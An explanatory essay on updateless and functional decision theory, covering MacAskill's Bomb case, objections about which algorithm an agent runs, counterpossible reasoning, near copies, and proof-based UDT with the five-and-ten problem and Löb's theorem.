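Besides breaking ties, UDT1.1 can keep an agent from settling for a worse outcome. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates the agent seeing the opposite result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent that expects its simulated self to choose $10 does best by choosing $10 too, and the simulated self can reason the same way. Both may therefore choose $10, although both would do better if they chose $20. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it chooses $20 whichever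 way the coin lands.

The flaw is easy to repair when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. But logical correlations had failed to coordinate even two copies with the same goal, so Dai doubted that they would always lead agents with different goals to a fair outcome. He suggested that someone might have to specify a fair way of merging preferences and then find a way to get agents to join. This counts against the hope that shared values will emerge from logical dependence alone.

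### What the repair leaves out

Finding the best policy takes an enormous amount of computation. An agent that has made ten yes-or-no observations could have received any of 1,024 sequences. If it can choose between two acts after each sequence, there are 2^1,024 policies, or roughly 10^308. UDT1.1 therefore defines the best choice, but a real agent could not find it by checking every policy.

UDT1.1 agents still update on what they learn by calculating. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. In a 2023 reply to cousin_it's list of open problems, Dai explained that the predictor might expect the agent to simulate it, learn the prediction, treat that prediction as settled, and take both boxes regardless. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent's greater intelligence costs it the million dollars.

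Being able to predict an opponent can also hurt an agent in bargaining. Suppose two players each name a share of $10, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than $10. A person facing a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will predict this demand and settle for $1. Dai wrote that the obvious remedy is for the agent to be updateless about logical facts as well. How to do this without causing other problems is still an open question.

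### Two separate choices

UDT differs from CDT both in how the agent treats observations and in what it thinks depends on its choice. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences by classifying decision theories on two axes.

One axis is the familiar division into evidential, causal and functional theories. The other concerns observations. An updateful agent evaluates acts and conditions on what it has observed, while an updateless agent evaluates policies and does not. If d is an act, x an observation and π a policy, the quantities that the agents maximise are

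updateful: E[U | d, x] or E[U | do(d), x]

updateless: E[U | π] or E[U | do(π)].

Evidential agents use the versions without do(). Causal and functional agents both use do(), but only the functional agent's graph includes logical dependence. This gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
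| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the boxes are transparent, every updateful agent takes both and every updateless agent takes one, whether or not it accounts for logical dependence. An updateless CDT agent takes one box because its policy helps cause the prediction. But it defects against its copy because it treats an intervention on its policy as changing only its own physical program.

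Comparing policies is not enough to make an agent updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that compares policies but still conditions on its observations nearly always behaves like one that compares acts. For instance, once it has conditioned on seeing a full box, it treats the box as full whichever policy it considers.

Dropping the observations also removes one of the main objections to EDT, that an ordinary EDT agent pays in the termite blackmail case. If the chance of termites is t, a policy of paying costs the homeowner an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely, so an updateless EDT agent refuses. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also needs only correlations, which people can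 observe, and no theory of logical causation.

UDT itself is harder to classify. Dai intended it to be evidential, and according to Soares, Dai still hopes to derive it from conditioning under logical uncertainty. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT, because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. They admit that neither UDT nor FDT is formally defined precisely enough for a firm comparison. They also simplify FDT by treating it as choosing a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT intervenes only on the output for the current observation, which makes it closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1.

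### The Bomb case

Giving up $100 after an unlucky toss is a mild loss. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, the philosopher MacAskill (2019) devised a case with a much worse one. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

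The case is easiest to analyse if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. MacDermott and colleagues recommend defining the prediction this way in any problem where the agent sees the result of a prediction. Otherwise an agent could adopt a policy of doing the opposite of whatever it sees predicted, which would make an accurate prediction impossible.

CDT and EDT agents take Right. An updateless agent compares two policies. If its policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, it will almost certainly see one and lose $100. If its policy is to take Left, there is almost certainly no bomb and it loses nothing, but in one case in 10^24 it burns to death. If burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing L dollars, the Left policy has an expected cost of L/10^24, which is less than $100 if L is less than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion). An updateless agent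 that considered burning to death worse than that would take Right, but most people accept much larger risks of death to save less than $100. MacAskill's conclusion that an FDT agent takes Left therefore depends on the agent's values, though it is reasonable to assume that L is below 10^26.

MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each act will lead to should choose the one with the highest utility. The agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so it doesn't need to average over possible outcomes. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and answers that a similar principle could be stated for near certainty. He finds the recommendation to take Left much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

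*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, repeats the objection and adds another case. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, according to its simulation, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. The simulation is right 99.9% of the time. Before falling asleep, people would want to be the kind who cut off the leg. Thirty years after waking, however, cutting off a leg cannot make it any more likely that they were woken. Bentham's Bulldog concludes, as causal decision theorists do about Newcomb's problem, that the disposition is useful but the act is irrational.

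### The view from the prior

Defenders of updatelessness reply that the predictor's failure rate has to be taken into account. Suppose a trillion trillion agents face her. If all of them would take Left even on seeing a bomb, about one finds a bomb and burns, and the rest pay nothing, whereas if all of them would take Right, nearly every one pays $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take Left could never see the bomb. Such an agent can end up in MacAskill's situation only through an error so rare that, before the prediction, it was worth risking.

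This shows why the policy is a good one, but not why an agent should follow it once the error has happened. MacAskill can limit the comparison to agents who see a bomb, and among those, the ones who take Right do far better. Both sides appeal to how much utility agents get, but they count different agents. MacAskill similarly objects that it is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures, and the answer affects which theory does best.

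An EDT agent can accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, because the principle doesn't apply when the agent can't see inside the opaque box. Some of those who answered Bentham's Bulldog in 2026 therefore went too far when they wrote that the same reasoning would lead an agent to take both boxes. The principle does forbid taking one box when both are transparent, and it forbids paying the driver in Parfit's desert case after reaching the city. Anyone who accepts it therefore has to say that a rational agent will die in the desert if the driver can tell what the agent will do.

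Another reply is that the agent can't tell whether it is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows it is real. A selfish simulation would also have no reason to save someone else $100. Defenders answered that if the real agent can use its consciousness to tell that it is real, the simulation lacks something that may affect the decision and is a poor guide to it. They also denied that an agent must be selfish. The uncertainty may therefore give an agent a reason to take Left, depending on what it cares about. Dai's theory doesn't require this uncertainty.

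### Keeping a commitment

One can also accept what updateless agents do without calling each act rational by itself. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent that acts as it would ideally have committed to act gets the same results as one that had the chance to make the commitment. They note that the philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham had already proposed similar ideas. A recent version of this approach treats updatelessness as a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational choice.

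The argument starts with a blackmailer who threatens only people he predicts will pay. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be useful to commit in advance to refusing. Nobody can list all such situations, so a person could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If she is later threatened, she refuses out of loyalty to her past self, though she can admit that paying would be better for her now.

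In the Bomb case, such a person takes Left even though she can see that it will kill her and gain her nothing. She doesn't have to believe that she is changing the past or helping other versions of herself. Whether a human being could do this is a psychological question, separate from whether the commitment was a good one to make. People do sometimes keep promises that harm them, so taking Left may make more sense as an act of loyalty, even if it seems absurd as a way of getting what she wants.

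This makes updateless behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to be loyal when the stakes are this high. MacAskill can agree that the commitment was worth making and still say that the agent should now break it. Timing is also a problem, because someone who first hears of the idea in front of the boxes has no earlier promise to keep, whereas a UDT agent takes Left whether or not it made one.

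The account also has to specify which past self the agent should be loyal to. Suppose the stranger in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. A past self who didn't know the digit would want to commit to paying. One who had already calculated that it was even would know that committing meant losing $100. The two could have the same values and disagree only because one had calculated the digit.

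## Whether there is a fact about which computation one runs

An agent that follows TDT, FDT or UDT has to know which computation it carries out, and what else in the world would differ if that computation returned something else. The examples so far supplied both facts. Andy's copy was an exact copy, and the diagrams had an arrow wherever the story needed one. In real cases, someone has to work out what counts as a copy and where the arrows go, and critics doubt that there are facts that settle either question.

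### Two calculators

MacAskill argues that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes, compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows –5.

If the sign on the foreign calculator means what ours does, that calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, so the two calculators run different algorithms. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The machinery is the same either way. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret what they display.

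This is a problem for FDT because the theory treats correlations differently depending on where they come from. An FDT agent takes one box if the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if the prediction merely correlates with the agent's choice. If it is a matter of interpretation which algorithm the predictor runs, then so is what the agent should do. FDT can't avoid the problem by counting any two processes with matching outputs as the same algorithm, because a gene could match the agent's choices as well as a simulation does.

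The minus sign matters less than it seems to, because both displays depend on the same sum, however people read the foreign one. If 2 + 3 had come to 6, the ordinary calculator would have shown 6 and the foreign one –6. Similarly, suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that runs a copy of the agent and then reverses the copy's answer. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 0 if its computation returns "cooperate" and 3 if it returns "defect", so it defects. To make this choice, it needs to know how the opponent's act varies with its own output, but it doesn't have to decide whether the opponent really runs the same algorithm.

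Yudkowsky and Soares allow this answer. They write that they posit a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead say the decision-makers depend on each other. But then the theory relies entirely on this relation of dependence.

### A match by accident

MacAskill also points out that, on the usual accounts, one physical system may run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposes that its algorithm returned a different output, it must also suppose that the economy behaved differently. That change in the economy could matter far more than the contents of any box, even though it has nothing to do with the choice.

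Yudkowsky and Soares can't exclude the economy just because it has no shared history with the agent. In their view, two calculators on opposite sides of the universe depend on the same function even if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. They do exclude some coincidences. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. But a colour isn't the result of a calculation, so this example doesn't show how to treat a process that matches a calculation step by step.

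One could require the process to match the algorithm on other inputs as well. A calculator passes this test because it also gives the right answer to other sums, whereas a run of share prices that matched one calculation by luck would fail. But a predictor's notes about one agent facing one choice might also fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares want those notes to count.

A better answer starts from what the agent can expect. A match that it doesn't know about has no effect on its calculations. If it discovers that share prices have tracked its past choices, it should ask whether they will track the next one. If the match was pure luck, the agent has no reason to expect it to continue and can ignore the economy when it decides. If it does have a reason, the match is no longer an accident. This deals with MacAskill's case, but it replaces the fact about algorithms that FDT was supposed to rely on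 with a judgement about probabilities.

### How much of a person is the algorithm

Defenders of FDT can also argue that the "you" a predictor must reproduce is only a simple decision procedure, which is part of the much longer calculation that makes up the whole person. A predictor may be able to tell that someone will take one box without knowing what she would draw on a blank sheet of paper. Different calculations can share a step in this way. For example, one person might check whether 7 divides 1,331, and another might do the same division while checking whether 1,331 is prime.

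Two strangers might face a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. If they reason about the payoffs in the same way, they will make the same choice. Their choices match because both result from the same short calculation, not because either stranger controls the other. They would probably fail if they had to draw identical pictures, since a drawing depends on much more about the person making it.

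This explains why a twin or a predictor need not resemble the agent in every respect. It works less well for someone undecided between CDT and FDT, because her memories and temperament may affect how she decides. It also doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, because a short algorithm is as open to reinterpretation as a long one.

Saying that two agents run the same procedure leaves open what the procedure includes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for functional decision theory (FDT), the agent intervenes on the output of FDT for its own probabilities, graph and observations, and its model includes the utilities it assigns to outcomes. Two agents who want different things therefore intervene on different nodes, even if both follow FDT. On this definition, agents run the same computation only if they already have the same utility function, so the shared computation can't explain why they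 would come to share values.

Schwarz (2018), a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, reads the theory more broadly in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his reading, the agent supposes that FDT recommends a certain act, and therefore that every follower of FDT does that act in the same problem. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although a CDT agent in his position would have a much better life.

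A reader objected that the story requires every ancestor to have reasoned the same way, which leads to an infinite regress. Schwarz answered that he never meant the match between father and son to be certain, so nothing in the story is impossible. A defender of FDT might do better to say that the father had different beliefs and observations, and so ran a different computation. But the defender would still have to say whether the father's choice would have differed if the son's computation had returned something else.

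### Supposing the impossible

That supposition is a counterpossible, like those TDT needs. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, writes it as f(x) = c, where f is a fixed decision function that in fact returns b when given problem x.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way around this: the agent could ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. An agent can use a different function without contradiction, but Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to change along with the choice, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function treats that function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

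They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. They add that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mainly about how predictions of its acts would change. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. People can describe this failure, and the description would seem just as sensible after someone proved that P and NP differ. In standard logic, however, anything follows from a contradiction, so no such description is more correct than any other.

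Schwarz argues that when mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and then reject the supposition. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities are incoherent. While supposing that f(x) = c, the agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that f(x) is not c. It then gives probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to one of their consequences, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem of Joyce's applies to their theory, but Schwarz notes that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

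Schwarz also asks what the agent may hold fixed. Suppose FDT in fact returns B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent imagines that FDT returned A in the first problem, does FDT still return B′ in the second? If its output in the second problem can change, the agent might choose an act in the first because of the advantages of doing something else in the second.

Schwarz suggests a supposition that avoids impossibility: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This could be true, since some possible agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the agent is certain that it follows FDT and holds this fixed, and Schwarz doesn't see why. The philosopher Kocurek likewise argues that the problem of counterpossibles arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely applies to human agents but may apply to artificial ones.

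The effect of Schwarz's suggestion depends on how the agent carries out the supposition. If the agent supposes that only the effects of its being that kind of agent are different, then a predictor who studied it would have predicted differently, but a separately built twin would stay the same. The agent would take one box and defect against this twin, much as an updateless CDT agent does. If the agent instead revises its beliefs as though it had learned what kind of agent it is, it also changes what it expects of the twin, but this is evidential reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares want the twin's choice to change while the smoker's lesion stays the same, and Schwarz's supposition does not achieve this by itself.

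### Whether causal decision theory has the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is no better off, because a CDT agent imagines performing a different act while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a case in which her decision function returns "one box". He adds that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't appeal to impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's version plausibly doesn't. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, arguing that CDT holds fixed only which things causally depend on the act, not the initial conditions, so the agent never has to imagine initial conditions that guarantee one act followed by a different act.

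Schwarz seems to be right. We can suppose without contradiction that Andy's computer runs a slightly different program at 8 a.m. and therefore takes one box. Andy may be certain that this won't happen, but it wouldn't violate any law of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that both theories consider acts a deterministic agent will not perform, but not that both have to consider contradictions.

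CDT avoids the contradiction by holding the copy's behavior fixed. If Andy's program differs only at 8 a.m., the behavior of the copy that ran at 7 a.m. is unchanged. FDT requires the two to change together, so an FDT agent needs the stronger supposition and a rule for working out what follows from it.

### Drawing the arrows by hand

In *Two Attempts* and a longer report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein tried to state such a rule with a graph of logical and causal relations. Each algorithm gets its own node, and the agent compares acts by intervening on the node for its own algorithm, as in TDT. They call this a graphical version of UDT.

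Their most useful example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They think the agent should use a graph like this one, where A() is its algorithm and X is a source of randomness:

```
          A()          X
         /   \        /
        v     v      v
  agent's act   opponent's act
         \        /
          v      v
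           utility
```

With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. In general, if the opponent matches the agent with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 75%.

The calculation is simple because we drew the arrow from A() to the opponent's act ourselves. Soares and Fallenstein admit that they have no general method for drawing such arrows. The agent would have to identify algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out, and recognise its own even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. Finding every perfect copy of its algorithm would still not be enough to produce the graph above, because this opponent isn't a perfect copy.

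They also don't know how a change at one logical node should affect the others. An opponent whose program refers to the agent's algorithm clearly changes with it. They ask what happens to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, or that rely on an imperfect model of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares face the same gap when they look for an operation that would revise the agent's probabilities as if a logical statement were true. The agent could use it, for example, to work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They write that it isn't clear how to define this operation, and they avoid defining it by giving the agent the graph in advance. Their formula then works, but the graph already contains the answer to the disputed question.

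### A near copy

Two opponents can have the same record against an agent and still raise different problems. Suppose a programmer copies the agent's program and adds a patch that reverses the answer if the result of a long calculation is even. The agent hasn't done the calculation but thinks there is a 10% chance of an even result. It knows exactly how its opponent uses its algorithm, so it can draw an arrow and set s to 90%. Cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

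Suppose another team wrote the opponent's program from scratch. That program doesn't contain the agent's program or a model of it, but in similar games the two have made the same choice 90% of the time. If the agent draws no arrow, it treats the opponent's choice as fixed, and defecting is better by 1. If it treats the two programs as one computation, cooperating is better by 1. If it draws an arrow with a strength of 90%, it also cooperates, but it has taken that figure from a statistical correlation of the kind FDT tells agents to ignore in the smoking lesion.

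Comparing the two programs line by line wouldn't help, because changing one line can reverse every answer and changing a thousand can leave every answer the same. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant features, such as whether two agents make similar jokes, but isn't just how much their choices agree. He thinks there is no such measure. Since Newcomb's predictor presumably doesn't run exactly the agent's algorithm, he concludes that FDT gives no clear answer even in Newcomb's problem.

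If only exact copies count as running the same computation, changing a single line of code could turn cooperation into defection. MacAskill objects to this sort of sensitivity to arbitrarily small changes in FDT. He also objects that the theory fails to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

A shared decision procedure can help with some near copies. If two programs differ only in how they draw pictures, they can still contain the same procedure for choosing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agent can draw arrows from that procedure to both acts. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*) relies on this kind of dependence, in which multiple implementations of one function have the same result for logical reasons. But if two teams write different procedures that usually agree, their programs don't implement the same function.

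### Using conditional probabilities instead

An obvious way to handle near copies is to drop the arrows. The agent can ask how probable each outcome is given that its function returns a certain act, and replace the intervention in FDT's formula with ordinary conditioning:

argmax over a of E[V | FDT(P, x) = a].

The 90% record now counts the same whether the opponent runs a patched copy or an independent program, provided the agent expects the record to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope to define FDT this way, and call it "an evidential version of FDT". They don't adopt it because they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same problem. If the function doesn't return a, an agent that knows all the logical facts gives probability zero to the statement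 that it does, so the conditional probability is undefined.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the proposal would fail even if someone solved this problem, because it turns FDT into updateless EDT. His main example is a predictor who looks for a gene instead of simulating the agent. In the earlier version of this case, 99% of people who take one box and 1% of people who take both have the gene, and the predictor fills the box for anyone who has it. If the agent expects its function's output to follow the same pattern, then given the output "one box", it probably has the gene. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The agent takes one box, but FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. By the same reasoning, it refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

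He then considers a repair in which the agent counts only the evidence its output gives about other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so the agent would be free to smoke. But suppose an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output is now evidence about what another algorithm returned, so the agent again refuses to smoke. Adding an algorithm between the lesion and the illness shouldn't change whether smoking is sensible.

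The argument succeeds against the formula because, once the agent conditions on its own output, the formula doesn't distinguish a copy from a gene. The theory is also updateless in the relevant sense if the agent conditions on what its function would return for each observation rather than on the observation itself.

The agent can still smoke if its prior already includes full knowledge of its own program and preferences, and the lesion affects its choice only through these. It then already has all the evidence about the lesion that its choice could give. But it hasn't yet worked out what its program will return, so its output is still evidence about a simulation of that program. Such an agent therefore smokes and takes one box, as FDT recommends. The cases that Bentham's Bulldog describes are a problem only for agents that don't know themselves this well, which includes every human being.

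### What an updateless evidential theorist would accept

Bentham's Bulldog intends the collapse into updateless EDT as an objection, but someone who already favours that theory can accept it. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An updateless evidential theorist doesn't need a fact about which algorithm a brain runs, because she only asks what its output would be evidence of. She can use the foreign calculator without deciding what its minus sign means, and weigh a near copy's choice by how well her own choice predicts it.

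She can also accept a principle that Bentham's Bulldog uses against FDT, namely that the agent's choice shouldn't depend on which of two methods the predictor used if both always give the same prediction. He imagines one predictor who checks for a gene and another who runs a simulation, each right 99.9% of the time and wrong about the same people. FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses the gene and only one when it's the simulation. If both methods send a signal and the first to arrive determines what is in the box, he thinks it plainly doesn't matter which arrives first.

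A functional decision theorist can answer that the predictions always agree in fact, but would differ if the agent's function returned something else, because the simulation would change and the gene would not. That answer is consistent but relies on the kind of counterpossible that Bentham's Bulldog rejects. The evidential theorist doesn't need that counterpossible, but she has to take one box against the gene predictor whenever her output is still evidence about the gene, and refrain from smoking whenever it is still evidence about the lesion. She must also accept the drawbacks of being updateless, including taking Left in the Bomb case.

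Conditioning on the output of a function avoids one of the stranger results of ordinary EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and if so, she must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An EDT agent who is nearly certain that she will take $1 regards taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes $1. But a ray would change her action without changing her function's output. An agent who instead conditions on her function returning "$100" has no reason to expect a ray, so she takes the $100.

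This works only if she can form a sensible belief about what would follow from an output that she is nearly certain her function won't give. If she could prove that it returns "$1", she would assign "$100" a probability of zero and couldn't condition on it.

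## Predicting one's own choice by proof

An agent that knows its own source code can try to predict its choice by proving theorems about that code, as it would for any other program. Proof-based UDT, a version of updateless decision theory, uses such proofs instead of a graph whose arrows someone has to draw by hand. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) credits the precise model to Vladimir Slepnev.

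### Searching for the best provable result

The theory treats the agent's world as a program, U, which contains the agent's own program, A, and returns the agent's utility. The agent has the code of both. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs, and looks for proofs of statements of the form

A() = a → U() = u.

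This means "if my program returns act a, then my utility is u". Soares and Fallenstein give the following algorithm:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, check for each act whether PA proves that the act leads to it.
3. Return the first act for which PA proves this. If there is none, go on to the next outcome.
4. If the list of outcomes runs out, return the first act on the list of acts.

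In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. PA doesn't prove that either act leads to 3, because the copy's choice always matches the agent's. It does prove that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates.

The agent can account for its copies without finding them first. If its world contains a disguised copy, and PA can prove that the two programs always return the same result, then proofs about the outcome will take the copy into account. But PA can't prove this about an independently written program that agrees with the agent 90% of the time, so the problem of near copies remains.

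The algorithm also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof exists without searching forever. No computer could run the algorithm, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best choice. The definition covers only cases where the agent can prove what an act leads to, which excludes most situations that involve chance.

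### Taking $5 instead of $10

The arrow in these statements is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if PA proves that the agent won't take a certain action, it also proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then Y", whether Y is that the agent gets nothing or that it gets a million dollars.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the danger with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 yields x and taking $10 yields y, for any x and y among 0, 5 and 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches long enough, it always takes the $5, even though there seems to be no way to prove that $5 is the better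 choice.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system such as PA can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can also prove. This is surprising, because one might expect it to prove the implication for every statement.

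The proof uses a self-referential statement Q, defined as "if Q is provable, then P". Suppose Q is provable. The system can check the proof, so it also proves that Q is provable. From this and Q it proves P, and by assumption P is true if it is provable. So if Q is provable, then P, which is the statement Q itself. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system proves Q, and then P.

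In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
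5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. PA can establish this from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is to use P to judge what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't correct this mistake, and the agent never gets the experience that would.

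This agent's program is lopsided because it takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for proofs about both acts and take the better act. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this simple world, where the correct result is very easy to prove. But someone could replace the world's program with a more complicated one that does the same thing. The correct proofs would get longer while the spurious one stayed about as short as before, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

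Making the agent uncertain about itself isn't enough either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still reason the same way within that 95%. Having the agent occasionally try each act at random, to learn what the act leads to, can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who can read its code might overlook a rare, random theft, but would not hire an agent that steals whenever it expects to profit. The results of its random thefts therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it deliberately chose to steal.

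People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never takes that option.

### Doing what one can prove one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev (2011) describes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent now follows three steps:

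1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a utility that PA proves the act leads to.
3. Take the act with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it has no such proof, and this step never makes the agent take the $10. This rules out spurious proofs that begin by showing that the agent won't take the $10.

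Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem. The world's program calls A once to fill the boxes and again to pay the agent. From that code alone, PA proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box leads to $42. Taking one box can't lead to both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then immediately take one box, which would make PA unsound. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the correct amounts and takes one box.

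Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that an agent following the rule seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and says it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any act that has probability zero, but in at least one formal framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small value.

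He also shows that agents of a certain simple type need it. For each act, such an agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, every utility would be provable for that act, so the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

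The agent can prevent this by trying the highest possible utility first for every act. If it can prove that it won't take an act, it then assigns that act the highest utility, so a spurious proof can't count against the act. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best result in every world of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm is protected in the same way because it goes through the outcomes from best to worst.

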